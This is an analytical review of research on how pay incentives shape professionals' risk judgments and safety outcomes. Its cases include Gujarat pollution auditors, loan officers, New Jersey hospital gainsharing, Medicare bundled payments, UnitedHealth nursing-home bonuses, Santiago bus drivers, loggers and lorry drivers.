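Professional inspectors often depend on the companies they inspect. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee, which averaged about 24,000 rupees ($480) among plants that reported paying one. Proper sampling and analysis at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

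Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years. Of 473 plants, a random half continued as before. At the others, the researchers made several changes at once:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor by lot. A plant could no longer shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.
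- **A central pool.** Auditors received their money from a fund raised for the study, so they no longer depended on the plant for payment.
- **A fixed fee.** Every audit paid 45,000 rupees whatever the report concluded. This covered the average cost of taking the readings and left a small margin.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, at the same places and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about the back-checks, but in the first year the researchers set no penalty for inaccuracy.
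- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The changes support each other. Higher fees without back-checks would have let auditors keep the extra money and continue to invent readings. With back-checks alone, plants would still have chosen their auditors, so auditors would have had a reason to build a reputation for leniency. Random assignment at the old price would have left auditors with too little money to do the work.

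Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old system. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit and 73% as in the narrow range just below it. The back-checks found 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The reform reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

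Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants in the reform. The improvement therefore did not come simply from hiring more honest auditors. The researchers estimated that an auditor who began doing the work properly spent an extra 26,000 rupees per plant and received an extra 21,000, so the higher fee did not make honest work more profitable.

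About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution at plants in the reform was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to that difference, which falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the worst plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because accurate reports put the worst polluters at the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or had the power disconnected in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%.

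The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. There is suggestive evidence that paying for accuracy had an effect. Pollution readings in the reformed audits fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the accuracy bonus began. Readings in the ordinary audits showed no such jump. However, the researchers did not randomise the timing, and they also showed auditors how the new formula scored their first-year readings, so auditors may have responded to the scores as well as to the money.

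The Gujarat auditors improved much more than the advisers whom Moore and colleagues rewarded for accuracy. One likely reason is that many of the auditors had knowingly been making numbers up and could stop when it no longer paid, whereas the advisers seem to have believed their valuations. The auditors' work was also easy to check, because a second team could measure the same chimney ten days later. But no second measurement can show that a plant supervisor has judged a risk to be 1 in 15,000 when it is really 1 in 5,000.

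### Loan officers and delayed rewards

Loan officers, like many safety inspectors, decide whether to let something go ahead, and a bad approval may take months to come to light. Cole, Kanz and Klapper, in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, recruited experienced loan officers from Indian banks to review real applications from small businesses. The researchers already knew which borrowers had repaid. Each session contained six files: four good loans, one loan that had defaulted and one application that the original lender had refused. The main analysis covers 206 officers and 14,369 decisions.

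Under the basic contract, an officer earned 20 rupees for approving a loan that was repaid, nothing for approving one that defaulted, and 10 rupees for refusing an application. An officer who cared only about the money would therefore approve any loan with a better than even chance of repayment. A second contract penalised defaults, and a third paid for every approval, whether or not the loan was repaid.

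Loan officers paid for every approval made more loans, but the average quality was lower. The bank's profit per loan was lower than under the basic contract by up to 5% of the median loan size, or about $320. When officers faced a penalty for defaults, they examined files more carefully and caught more bad loans. Profit per loan rose by up to 3.5% of the median loan size, and the volume of lending fell only slightly. Officers paid for every approval still rejected some applications, although approving them all would have earned them the most. Cole and colleagues suggest that these officers cared about their careers or reputations.

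The officers also rated how risky each applicant was. Their pay did not depend on these ratings, and the researchers told them that session staff would never review the ratings. Officers paid for every approval still rated applicants as up to 0.3 standard deviations safer than officers on other contracts rated comparable applicants. This is some of the most direct evidence that a pay scheme can alter a professional's assessment of risk as well as the final decision. It is not conclusive, because the officers earned nothing for accurate ratings, and one who had decided to approve a doubtful loan may have entered a favourable rating for consistency without believing it.

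Either explanation would be a problem for an organisation that relies on its staff's risk ratings. A bank that began paying for volume could end up with worse loans while its records showed them as safer.

In some sessions, the researchers paid the officers three months later instead of immediately. The delay reduced the officers' effort in examining files by between 5% and 14%, depending on the measure, and reduced loan quality by less. The delay also reduced the harm from paying for every approval. The simplest explanation is that people care less about money they must wait for, so a delay weakens both good and bad incentives.

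Banks usually defer bonuses so that they can see how a decision turns out before paying for it. In this experiment, the researchers knew the outcomes from the start and based even the immediate payments on them. The result therefore measures what an employer loses by making staff wait, but not what it gains by learning more in the meantime. Deferral could still be much better than paying at once for approvals of unknown quality.

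The researchers also tested something close to a clawback. Some officers received 200 rupees at the start of a session and could lose the money by approving bad loans. These officers examined files more carefully and lent more cautiously, but the profitability of their loans improved only moderately. Extra caution does not help a bank when staff refuse good borrowers, or a plant when a supervisor shuts it down over a trivial risk.

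The officers never met an applicant, and their decisions did not affect whether anyone got a loan. The effects might differ at banks that expect officers to find customers or pursue late payments.

### Airline captains who received no bonus

*The impact of management practices on employee productivity* (Gosnell, List and Metcalfe, 2020) reports a fuel-saving experiment with Virgin Atlantic captains on ordinary commercial flights. The experiment did not test any payment to the captains themselves. Monitoring and targets increased fuel saving the most, so an airline can apparently save fuel without linking its captains' pay to it.

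Job satisfaction also improved, and in the working-paper version Gosnell and colleagues report that captains overwhelmingly wanted more engagement from management. By contrast, captains at the Australian airline complained about a graph of everyone's discretionary fuel. The way Virgin introduced its scheme may have helped. Union representatives and experienced captains took part in designing it, according to CBSM's *Virgin Atlantic's Airline Captains Improve Fuel Efficiency*, and the feedback covered each captain's own performance.

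The abstract reports improvements in fuel use, job satisfaction and carbon emissions but does not mention safety. The trial was also far too short to reveal a change in the accident rate. The experiment therefore provides no evidence on whether a personal fuel bonus would be safe.

### Catastrophes, careers and large sums

In experiments, participants gain little by taking a risk and personally lose little if the outcome is bad. A student in Bonn could gain about 25 cents by withholding treatment from a patient with high needs. The best-paid auditors in Gujarat earned about $350 more per audit than the worst-paid. Researchers can rarely afford to offer someone several years' salary, and they cannot ethically let a participant cause a deadly explosion.

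This could mislead in either direction. People who resist 25 cents might not resist enough money to pay off a mortgage, while people who would shortchange an imaginary patient might never risk a colleague's life. The effects also may not grow in proportion to the money, since the advisers in the company sale showed a strong bias even when paid a flat fee.

The failures in these experiments were also frequent. One in six of the loans in the officers' files had defaulted, so an officer with ordinary experience could learn what a bad loan looks like. A supervisor who faces a risk of 1 in 10,000 may retire without seeing the accident she is supposed to prevent. Researchers can therefore learn little from these experiments about the complacency that may develop when nothing goes wrong for twenty years.

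Most of the laboratory sessions lasted an hour or less, and even the Gujarat reform ran for only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the reform's benefits might fade if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors. Over a career, a pay scheme can also influence whom a company promotes and which norms new staff learn from their seniors. Random assignment keeps people from choosing the scheme that suits them. This makes cause and effect clearer, but it leaves out the effect that pay has through that choice.

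## Doctors and care providers paid to reduce costs

The students in the Bonn experiment could change only how much treatment each patient received. Practising doctors also decide whom to admit to hospital and, often, which hospital to use. When a group of New Jersey hospitals began paying doctors to reduce costs, the doctors seem to have changed whom they admitted and where, while treating patients much as before.

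Medicare, the American public insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, pays hospitals a fixed sum for each admission, depending on the diagnosis. A hospital therefore gains when a patient's care costs less. But Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they gain by doing more. Most doctors are independent contractors, and hospitals have little power to make them economise. Federal law also restricts payments to doctors for limiting care, so the New Jersey Gainsharing Demonstration needed a waiver. It began at 12 hospitals in July 2009. Eight continued after the first three years, and a second phase extended the scheme to 23 hospitals in April 2013.

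### How a doctor earned the bonus

For each admission, one doctor could earn a bonus. This was the surgeon if the patient had an operation and otherwise the physician in charge. *How Do Doctors Respond to Incentives?* (Alexander, 2020) describes a three-step calculation.

The organisers first used software to sort patients into types. Each type combined a diagnosis with one of four severity levels. For example, one type was a hip replacement at severity level two.

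They then set a maximum bonus for each type, using hospital costs across New Jersey from before the scheme. They found the 25th-percentile cost, which a quarter of cases came in below, and took a tenth of the average amount by which costs differed from it:

maximum bonus = 0.1 × (average cost − 25th-percentile cost)

Each maximum had to be between $100 and $2,000. The formula offers more money where costs vary widely, on the theory that wide variation is a sign of waste. The official evaluation, *Evaluation of the Medicare Physician Hospital Collaboration Demonstration* (Greenwald, Adamache and colleagues, 2014), gives the fraction as an eighth instead of a tenth. That would make the sums larger without changing which cases paid best.

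Finally, the organisers scaled the maximum according to how much the doctor had saved. One part of the bonus compared the doctor with others, and paid nothing if the cost was at or above the 90th percentile, the full amount at the 25th percentile, and a proportion in between. The other part compared doctors with their own earlier records, partly to make up for the fees they lost when patients went home sooner. It had a weight of two-thirds in the first year and one-third in the second, and the organisers had dropped it by the third.

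Suppose hip replacements of one type cost $12,500 on average, $10,000 at the 25th percentile and $15,000 at the 90th. The maximum bonus is a tenth of the $2,500 difference between the average and the 25th percentile, or $250. A surgeon whose case costs $12,000 is $3,000 below the 90th percentile, which is 60% of the $5,000 gap between the 90th and 25th percentiles. Under the third-year rules, she earns 60% of the maximum bonus, or $150.

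Under the first-year rules, the comparison with other surgeons is worth only a third as much, or $50. If her own cases used to cost $13,000, she has also cut her costs by $1,000. Dividing this by the $4,000 gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles gives her a quarter of the remaining two-thirds of the maximum, or about $42, for a total of $92. Under either set of rules, she keeps between five and six cents of each further dollar she saves, compared with the one cent the chemical plant supervisor kept under her personal 1% share.

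The payments were large enough for doctors to notice. Alexander calculates that the maximum averaged $444 for a medical patient (one who did not have surgery) and $702 for a surgical patient. For comparison, Medicare paid doctors $676 to repair a knee ligament in 2012. On average, doctors received a little over a fifth of the maximum. Most received between $2,000 and $4,000 every six months, though a minority received $10,000 or more, and one hospital reported paying individual doctors about $29,000.

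The scheme had no penalties, so doctors had nothing to lose by joining. But about as many held back at first as signed up immediately, according to Sean Hopkins of the New Jersey Hospital Association, which ran the scheme. In *Gainsharing program alters physician behavior* (2014), he says that the doubters did not believe the offer was bonus-only, and that the first cheques led a second group to join. The cheques came with a pie chart showing each doctor how much bonus they had earned and missed, so this scheme, like many pay schemes, introduced feedback and money together.

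The organisers took some precautions against harm. Doctors earned nothing extra for cutting costs below the 25th percentile, which limited the reward for skimping on care. The rules prohibited an increase in total admissions. Doctors who also worked at hospitals outside the scheme could earn bonuses on no more patients than they had brought to the participating hospital the year before. The organisers also looked for unusual changes, such as a 10% rise in a doctor's admissions or a 20% change in how long patients stayed.

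### Choosing patients instead of cutting care

Despite these precautions, the surgeon could easily earn more by bringing more of her robust patients to the participating hospital, without changing anyone's treatment. Suppose she has two hip-replacement patients of the same type, a robust one who costs $10,000 to treat and a frailer one who costs $15,000. If she treats both correctly, under the third-year rules she earns $250 for the first and nothing for the second.

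Alexander sets out the choice in a model. A doctor who admits a patient to a participating hospital chooses an amount of care, q, to maximise

λ[aq + max(α<sub>0</sub> − α<sub>1</sub>q, 0)] + (1 − λ)[(β + γ)q − C − bq²/2]

The first bracket is the doctor's income. It consists of a fee, a, for each unit of care, plus a bonus that starts at α<sub>0</sub> and shrinks by α<sub>1</sub> with each unit, but never falls below zero. The second bracket is the patient's benefit. Sicker patients, who have a higher β, gain more from care. Admission raises the benefit of each unit of care by γ, but places a fixed burden on the patient, C, in time, money and the risk of infection. The last term, which depends on b, makes each further unit of care less worthwhile than the one before. λ is the weight the doctor gives to income, between zero and one.

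If the doctor would have admitted the patient anyway, the bonus reduces the amount of care. But if the patient would otherwise have gone home, admission itself leads to more care. The net change for such a patient is

(γ − α<sub>1</sub> · λ/(1 − λ)) / b

When a doctor gives income a fifth of the weight, λ/(1 − λ) is one quarter. The newly admitted patient then receives more care than at home unless α<sub>1</sub> is more than four times γ. A bonus for low costs can therefore reward a doctor for an admission that raises costs.

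The model also predicts that moderately sick patients lose places when the number of admissions cannot grow. Doctors still admit the sickest patients, who benefit most, and now also admit the healthiest, who bring the largest bonuses.

### Healthier patients and unchanged costs

To test these predictions, Alexander used New Jersey hospital records from 2006 to 2013, covering about 1.2 million medical and 530,000 surgical admissions of Medicare patients. She followed patients and doctors from one hospital to another, which few medical datasets allow.

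Her main method, difference-in-differences, compares the change at participating hospitals with the change at other hospitals over the same period. If costs fell by $500 at participating hospitals and by $600 at the others, the estimated effect of the scheme would be a $100 increase. She also included doctor fixed effects, which remove lasting differences between doctors. The average doctor worked at about two hospitals, and 37% worked at some point in both a participating and a non-participating one, so she could compare the same doctor's patients with and without the bonus. The participating hospitals had volunteered, which is a weakness, but costs in the two groups had followed similar trends before the scheme began.

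Alexander measured patients' health with the Charlson index, which adds up points for 17 serious conditions, with more points for deadlier ones. For example, diabetes adds one point and cancer that has spread adds six. She calculated each patient's score from hospital visits other than the current one, so it reflects long-standing illness that a doctor might know about but that the bonus formula did not use.

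Among medical patients at participating hospitals, the average score fell by 0.09 from about 2.7, equivalent to one patient in eleven having one fewer condition such as diabetes. The fall was just as large among patients with the same diagnosis and severity, so doctors could apparently pick out patients who were cheaper to treat within groups the organisers had designed to be comparable.

Chance or a general improvement in health is unlikely to explain the result. Patients aged 50 to 64, whom the scheme did not cover, showed no similar change. When Alexander randomly assigned hospitals to an imaginary scheme 100 times, she never found an effect as large as the real one. Doctors also did not seem to exaggerate how ill their patients were to qualify for different bonuses, because recorded severity did not rise.

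Doctors seem to have changed both whom they admitted and where. The mix of patients admitted through emergency rooms became healthier, which must have come from decisions about whom to admit, because a doctor cannot send a patient already in one emergency room to another hospital to earn a bonus. For non-emergency medical patients whose diagnoses nearly always lead to admission, doctors could mainly change the choice of hospital. The mix of these patients at participating hospitals also became healthier, but that estimate is less certain.

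For surgical patients, the average score hardly changed. This fits the prediction that bonuses affect borderline decisions more than clear ones, since many surgical diagnoses almost always lead to admission. It may also be harder to predict which surgical patients will cost little to treat, because they are younger and more alike.

Alexander found no fall in costs once she took patients' health into account. Her central estimate for medical patients is an increase of $335 per admission, on an average of $9,360. The margin of error runs from a saving of about $410 to an increase of about $1,080, so the scheme may have saved a little, but probably not as much as 8%, or $750. Her central estimate for surgical patients is also an increase. She found no clear change in length of stay or the use of scans, which many doctors consider overused.

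A comparison between hospitals would miss a doctor who cut costs at every hospital. Alexander therefore also compared doctors by how much of their work the scheme would have covered if they had kept sending patients to the same hospitals as before. Doctors with more work covered by this measure did not order fewer scans, and their average costs rose by $268 per patient. One possible reason is that they ordered extra tests to justify admitting people who did not need to be in hospital. They did not admit more patients in total, but the patients they admitted were healthier.

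Some doctors reported cutting care because of the bonus. Anthony Granato, a critical care doctor, used to order 24 hours of heart monitoring, which cost more than $1,000 a day, whenever a patient left intensive care. He told Insurance Journal's *New Jersey Hospitals Pioneer Cost-Cutting Model* (2013) that he stopped mainly because of gainsharing, reasoning that a patient well enough to leave didn't need it. He also began prescribing antibiotics as pills instead of through a drip. At his hospital, Hunterdon Medical Center, the average Medicare admission cost $9,381 in 2012. The chief medical officer estimated that the same patients would have cost $12,138 under 2007 methods.

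Granato's account is good evidence that the scheme changed one doctor's idea of a reasonable precaution. It is compatible with Alexander's average, because other doctors may have changed nothing. The hospital's figures are weaker evidence, since they come from comparing Hunterdon with its own past, and the chief medical officer said nobody could tell how much of the saving came from gainsharing.

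### The savings in the first evaluation

The same kind of comparison explains the scheme's early reputation. In 2014 a US health agency published a profile crediting the scheme with a large saving. The New Jersey Hospital Association's *Federal 'Innovations Exchange' Features N.J. Hospital Pilot Program* (2014) put the saving at roughly 8.5% per admission and nearly $113 million in total, of which the hospitals had paid just under $19 million to doctors. The evaluation behind these figures covered only patients admitted to the participating hospitals, before and after the scheme began.

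Alexander repeated the exercise for medical patients in the first phase, then improved it one step at a time.

| Method | Estimated change in cost per admission |
|---|---|
| Participating hospitals only, before and after | −$420 |
| Also adjusting for patients' health | −$578 |
| Also comparing with other hospitals | +$588 |
| Also adjusting for differences between doctors | +$616 |

The first figure, a saving of about 4.5%, looks statistically convincing only if each admission is treated as independent evidence. But patients at the same hospital share its managers, prices and habits, and when Alexander allowed for this, the margin of error became much larger than the saving. The last three figures are not clearly different from zero either.

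Alexander attributes the misleading result partly to doctors choosing healthier patients. This would make a before-and-after comparison too favourable, but her analysis suggests it was not the main problem. Adjusting for patients' health made the apparent saving larger, and the saving became an increase in costs only when she added the other hospitals. The first evaluators' most serious mistake was probably leaving out a comparison group.

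The mistake mattered because hospitals applied to join the larger second phase in late 2011, before the official evaluators had delivered even an interim report. Their final report, which did use comparison hospitals, came out in September 2014, when the second phase was well into its second year.

### Possible harm to patients

Alexander measured patients' prior health, their treatment and its cost, but not whether they died, suffered complications or returned to hospital, so these findings do not show that the bonuses injured anyone.

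The change in admissions could have harmed two groups. Healthier patients who would otherwise have gone home spent time in hospital, where they risked catching infections that are often hard to treat. Because total admissions did not rise, some sicker patients were probably not admitted and so received less monitoring. They were probably worse off if doctors had previously admitted about the right number of such patients, or too few, but Alexander leaves open whether doctors had been admitting too many.

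The hospital association said that quality measures stayed the same or improved, and Hunterdon reported a stable death rate and fewer readmissions. These results are somewhat reassuring about the patients the hospitals admitted. However, a hospital that admits healthier people should have fewer deaths even if its care does not improve. Alexander cites research from several countries in which a Charlson score lower by a tenth was associated with 3% to 6% fewer deaths in hospital. A stable death rate is therefore somewhat less reassuring than it seems, and it leaves out anyone who became seriously ill after a doctor decided not to admit them.

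The hospital records also cannot show whether doctors deliberately looked for profitable patients or came to believe that mildly ill people would be safer in hospital.

### A lottery for joint replacements

Medicare later tested a different incentive in a way that avoided several of these problems. In 2014 it paid for nearly 500,000 hip and knee replacements, and the hospital stays alone cost roughly $6 billion, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of a Nationwide Medicare Bundled Payment Reform Program*. After the operation, hospital staff must decide whether the patient can safely go home or should first go to a nursing or rehabilitation facility. Going home is much cheaper, but a frail patient may fall or develop an infection that nobody notices.

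In April 2016 Medicare began to hold hospitals responsible for the total cost of each joint replacement, from admission until 90 days after discharge. Under this "bundled payment", a hospital received a bonus if its average spending was below a target and, from the second year, paid a penalty if it spent too much. Medicare also took account of quality measures, including complications. It chose metropolitan areas by lottery, and hospitals in those areas had to take part. Finkelstein, Ji and colleagues (2018) compared the chosen areas with the others after the first year. In the chosen areas, significantly fewer patients went to institutions after leaving hospital, but total Medicare spending per operation was not significantly different, according to Healio's *CJR may reduce health care utilization, Medicare spending for joint replacement* (2018).

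A saving became clearer over time. By September 2017, spending on hospitals, nursing facilities and other institutions had fallen by $812 (3.1%) more per operation in the areas first drawn in the lottery than in the control areas. Most of the saving was on nursing and rehabilitation facilities. The figure excludes the bonuses that Medicare paid to hospitals, so the net saving to the public was smaller.

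The scheme reduced the share of patients going to an institution by about 2.5 percentage points, after adjustment for differences between patients. The share fell from 42.2% to 31.6% in the areas selected for the scheme, but it also fell in the control areas, from 41.3% to 33.1%.

Patients did not appear to be harmed. Complications such as blood clots in the lungs and infected joints fell by almost the same small amount in both groups, to just over 4% of operations. The margin of error rules out an increase of more than about one complication per 500 operations. Deaths within 90 days did not rise either. However, these measures leave out pain and patients' ability to walk or look after themselves, which are major reasons for having the operation.

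Hospitals also had less scope to choose their patients. Nearly all the hospitals in an area had the same incentive, so a surgeon could not easily take healthy patients to a hospital with the bonus and sick ones to a hospital without it. The proportion of high-risk patients did not change relative to the control areas. The only sign of selection was a small relative fall in the share of patients who had first qualified for Medicare through disability.

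This is better evidence than any before-and-after study, but it does not show that cost bonuses are safe in general. If a patient went home too early and returned with an infection, the second stay counted against the hospital's target, so the hospital bore part of the cost of its own mistakes. A New Jersey doctor who did not admit a patient, by contrast, lost only the chance of a bonus. Doctors often disagree about who needs a nursing facility after a joint replacement, so hospitals may also have had many unnecessary stays to cut before they reached necessary ones.

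Also, the money went to hospitals, not directly to the nurses, surgeons and discharge planners who made the decisions. The trial therefore shows how organisations responded to an incentive, through whatever instructions and habits their managers introduced. A personal bonus for each patient sent home could have a different effect.

In a Medicare trial between 1991 and 1996, seven hospitals accepted a single negotiated price for heart bypass surgery that covered both the hospital and the doctors, and they could share any savings with the doctors. Greenwald and colleagues report that hospital costs fell, doctors received bonuses and quality improved. But the hospitals were centres of excellence that had agreed to these terms, so they were probably unusually confident of their results, and other hospitals could not count on doing as well.

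### Payments for fewer referrals and hospital transfers

Some incentives reward staff for sending fewer people to hospital. In England, several of the local bodies that bought hospital care for the National Health Service offered general practitioners a share of the savings if they referred fewer patients. A practice can reduce its referrals by treating a sore knee itself or by failing to refer someone with early signs of cancer. The delay may harm the patient with cancer, but both decisions count equally as savings unless someone reviews them.

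Similar payments to American nursing homes have caused controversy. UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest healthcare company, insures many residents and stations its own medical teams in about 2,000 homes. *Revealed* (Joseph, 2025), a Guardian investigation, reported that the company had secretly paid homes thousands of dollars in bonuses to help reduce hospital transfers. The homes received the money as "premium dividends" or "shared savings", according to Skilled Nursing News' *UnitedHealth ‘Secretly Paid’ Nursing Homes, Guardian Reports, as UHG Pushes Back* (2025).

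The bonuses depended on the number of hospital admissions per thousand residents. Homes with low rates received a payment and those with high rates received nothing, according to Becker's Hospital Review's summary of the Guardian's findings. Suppose a home with 100 insured residents is paid only if it has fewer than 20 admissions in a year. If it has had 19 by December, sending one more resident to hospital would cost it the entire bonus.

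Managers may also have applied pressure. An internal email reportedly showed that UnitedHealth supervisors had "budgets" for how many admissions were left. A nurse who knows that the budget is nearly used up may hesitate to call an ambulance, even if she gets none of the bonus.

The Guardian drew on thousands of confidential company and patient records, interviews with more than 20 current and former UnitedHealth and nursing home employees, and two whistleblower complaints. It described several residents who needed immediate hospital care but did not receive it after UnitedHealth staff intervened. Some had symptoms of a stroke, and delays in treating a stroke can cause permanent brain damage.

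UnitedHealth called the central accusation, that its employees had prevented hospital transfers, "verifiably false", according to an extract in Guts and Growth (2025). It defended the bonuses as a way to prevent unnecessary hospital stays, which it called costly and dangerous, and said its partnerships with nursing homes improved residents' health. It also said the Justice Department had reviewed the allegations and declined to pursue them, as RISE's *Guardian report exposes UnitedHealth's secret payments to nursing homes* noted.

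As the company argues, hospital stays can leave frail people confused, weaker or infected, and a medical team on site may treat a chest infection well enough to make a transfer unnecessary. A lower transfer rate could therefore come from better care, dangerous delay or both. The Justice Department's decision does not show which, because prosecutors can decline a case for many reasons, including a lack of proof that anyone broke the law.

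UnitedHealth briefed the offices of two US senators in July 2025, but the senators wrote afterwards that they still had questions about how the programmes worked and how they affected patients' safety. In a further letter, Wyden and Warren (2026) cited December 2025 reporting of allegations that at least three residents had died after the company delayed or denied care. In one case, an employee of Optum, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, allegedly refused a request to send a vomiting resident to hospital.

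If the accounts are accurate, staff in this programme kept some people out of hospital who needed to be there. The accounts do not show how often this happened, or whether it happened more than in homes without the bonus. Complaints are also unlikely to include residents who avoided a harmful hospital stay. To separate the effect of the payments from the effects of the medical teams and the admission budgets, researchers would need to compare deaths and emergencies among similar residents in homes with and without each one.

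## Pay and accident rates in transport and industry

The data are better for transport than for nursing homes because police record crashes, companies know roughly how far their vehicles travel, and drivers in a few places have been paid in different ways for similar work.

### Racing for passengers in Santiago

Until 2007 most bus drivers in Santiago, Chile, earned a piece rate for each passenger, while a minority earned a fixed wage. Johnson, Reiley and Muñoz (2015) compared the two systems in *The War for the Fare*. Passengers waited 13% less time under the piece rate, but the buses had 67% more accidents per kilometre.

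A fare cost about 50 US cents when Johnson and colleagues collected data for their 2005 working paper, and a driver on the piece rate kept 10% to 20% of it, or five to ten cents per passenger. A driver following close behind another bus found the stops already empty, so he had a reason to hang back or to overtake and reach the next stop first. In the paper's survey, 63% of piece-rate drivers said they "always" tried to pass when they caught up with another bus. Drivers also paid freelance timekeepers called *sapos* (frogs), who stood at stops and told them how long ago the last bus had passed.

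This rivalry helped passengers by keeping the buses apart. If people arrive at a stop at random, their average wait is

average wait = μ/2 + σ²/(2μ)

Here μ is the average gap between buses and σ² is the variance of the gaps. When a bus comes exactly every ten minutes, the variance is zero and the average wait is five minutes. If the gaps alternate between two and eighteen minutes, the same number of buses pass each hour, but the variance is 64 and the average wait rises to 8.2 minutes. Drivers on a fixed wage lost no pay when they bunched like this.

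In the working paper, the accident rates behind the 67% are 10.03 per million kilometres for buses on the piece rate and 5.98 for buses on the fixed wage. For accidents that the bus caused, the rates were 5.02 and 2.88. The fixed-wage rate of 2.88 is based on just 39 accidents in six months, compared with 1,941 for the much larger piece-rate fleet. Luck is still an unlikely explanation for the difference, because even allowing for random variation in such a small count, the piece-rate buses would have caused between 1.3 and 2.4 times as many accidents per kilometre as the fixed-wage buses.

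A bigger worry is that the two groups of buses belonged to very different businesses. An earlier paper on the same comparison, *How do driver compensation schemes affect bus system performance?*, explains that only two companies paid fixed wages, and both had recently won contracts for routes feeding metro stations. The city's other buses, about 8,000 of them, had as many as 3,000 owners. A large company with a new contract may train its drivers better, maintain its brakes better and dismiss more of the reckless drivers. The researchers measured waiting times on 32 selected routes, but they calculated accident rates from the total distance each fleet covered, so differences in traffic between routes could also have affected those rates.

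Piece-rate companies were less likely to report minor accidents, according to Salmon in *Report Report Report 1*, a review of the working paper. This known flaw may have made the gap look narrower than it was.

Salmon also quotes the paper's estimate that 55 fewer people a year would die if every bus in the city had the fixed-wage accident rate. Reiley told him that the waiting time at stake was worth $38,000 a day. That is about $14 million a year, or $250,000 for each life, before counting more than 1,700 injuries. Most rich countries' governments would pay far more than that to prevent a death. But the estimate of 55 lives depends on pay causing the whole gap in accident rates, which the comparison can't show.

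Santiago then planned to put all its drivers on a fixed wage, partly because of this research. The change could not show the effect of pay alone, because the same reform was due to replace the small owners with about a dozen large companies.

### Piece rates in other work

Accidents among Swedish loggers fell after they moved from piece rates to time wages in the 1970s, according to *Behavioural Control through Piece-Rate Wages* (Sundström-Frisk, 1984). Loggers can often save time by taking risks, and piece rates reward them for doing so. For example, when a felled tree catches in its neighbour, bringing it down safely takes several minutes, during which a logger paid by the tree earns nothing.

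The loggers' pay changed within the same trade, so this comparison avoids some of the problems in the Santiago one. But it compares injuries before and after the change, and safety equipment and training could have improved over the same years. Loggers who no longer need to hurry may also fell fewer trees. If injuries and output both drop by a quarter, each tree is as dangerous to fell as before. The loggers still benefit because they are injured less often, but the country benefits less if somebody else has to fell the remaining trees.

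Surveys cover many more occupations. *Piece Rates and Workplace Injury* (Bender, Green and Heywood, 2012) found that European workers on piece rates were more likely to report an injury, even after allowing for other differences between workers and their jobs. Johansson, Rask and Stenberg (2010) reviewed the literature and found that most of the relevant studies also linked piece rates with worse health or safety.

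So many similar results are unlikely to be a coincidence, but the studies may share a bias. Employers can pay piece rates only where they can count output, and that work often involves hazardous tasks such as cutting, lifting or driving. Comparing people in the same occupation does not fully remove this difference, because a category like "machine operator" covers both safe and dangerous machines. People who don't mind risk may also prefer jobs where they can earn more by hurrying. Finally, workers do not report every injury, so differences in survey results may partly reflect who reports injuries.

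Delivery riders who earn a fee for each order have a reason to ride fast and keep going when they are tired. The closest randomised evidence comes from an experiment by Fehr and Goette (2007), which raised bicycle couriers' pay per trip by 25% for four weeks, according to the National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024). The couriers who were most averse to losses eased off once they had earned a certain amount that day, but others did not. This suggests that a higher fee per order would not make every rider hurry more, although the experiment measured how hard the couriers worked and did not measure how often they crashed.

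### More money per mile, or pay by the hour

The courier experiment changed the pay level (how much the worker ends up earning) but not the pay method (what the employer pays for, such as a trip, a mile or an hour). The two are easy to confuse in research on lorry drivers, because much of it examines whether drivers who earn more per mile crash less. Such studies provide little evidence on whether paying by the mile is dangerous.

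A driver who wants $1,000 a week and averages 50 miles an hour must drive 2,500 miles at 40 cents a mile, which takes 50 hours. If her rate rises by 39% to 55.6 cents, she reaches $1,000 after about 1,800 miles and can stop after 36 hours. But each extra mile also pays more at the higher rate, so a driver who wants to earn as much as possible has more reason to keep going. We cannot tell from theory alone which response will be more common.

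Evidence in the National Academies report suggests that many American drivers cut their hours when they are paid more per mile. Belzer and Sedo (2018) estimated that drivers with the highest mileage rates worked about 60 hours a week, roughly the legal limit, and that drivers earning 18% less per mile worked about 70. But their model explained little of the variation between drivers. In a 1992 survey of 1,249 long-haul drivers, about three-quarters admitted to regularly breaking the limits on working hours. The odds of admitting this were about 20% lower among drivers earning at least 31 cents a mile than among those earning 21 cents or less.

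According to The Regulatory Review's *Can Increased Trucker Salaries Lead to Safer Roadways?* (2024), Ju and Belzer argue that higher pay could also help by encouraging drivers to keep honest logbooks, because those who earn more than the market rate have more to lose from dismissal.

How drivers are paid matters most when something other than driving takes up their time. American rules allow a lorry driver 11 hours of driving within 14 hours on duty. Most long-distance drivers earn nothing while they wait at a warehouse, but the wait still counts towards the 14 hours. For example, a driver who earns 50 cents a mile and averages 50 miles an hour normally covers 550 miles in 11 hours and earns $275. If a warehouse keeps her waiting for five hours, she has only nine left for driving. At her usual speed she would cover 100 fewer miles and lose $50. To earn her usual $275, she would have to average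 61 miles an hour. An hourly wage that covered the wait would remove her financial reason to speed up.

Electronic logging, which the United States fully enforced from late 2018, provides indirect evidence of this pressure. The devices made it harder to falsify driving hours, and violations of the hours rules fell by about a third, but speeding violations rose. A likely reason is that drivers who could no longer drive extra hours tried to cover more miles in each hour. Drivers can also still extend their working day by entering waiting time as rest, because the devices record driving automatically but not waiting.

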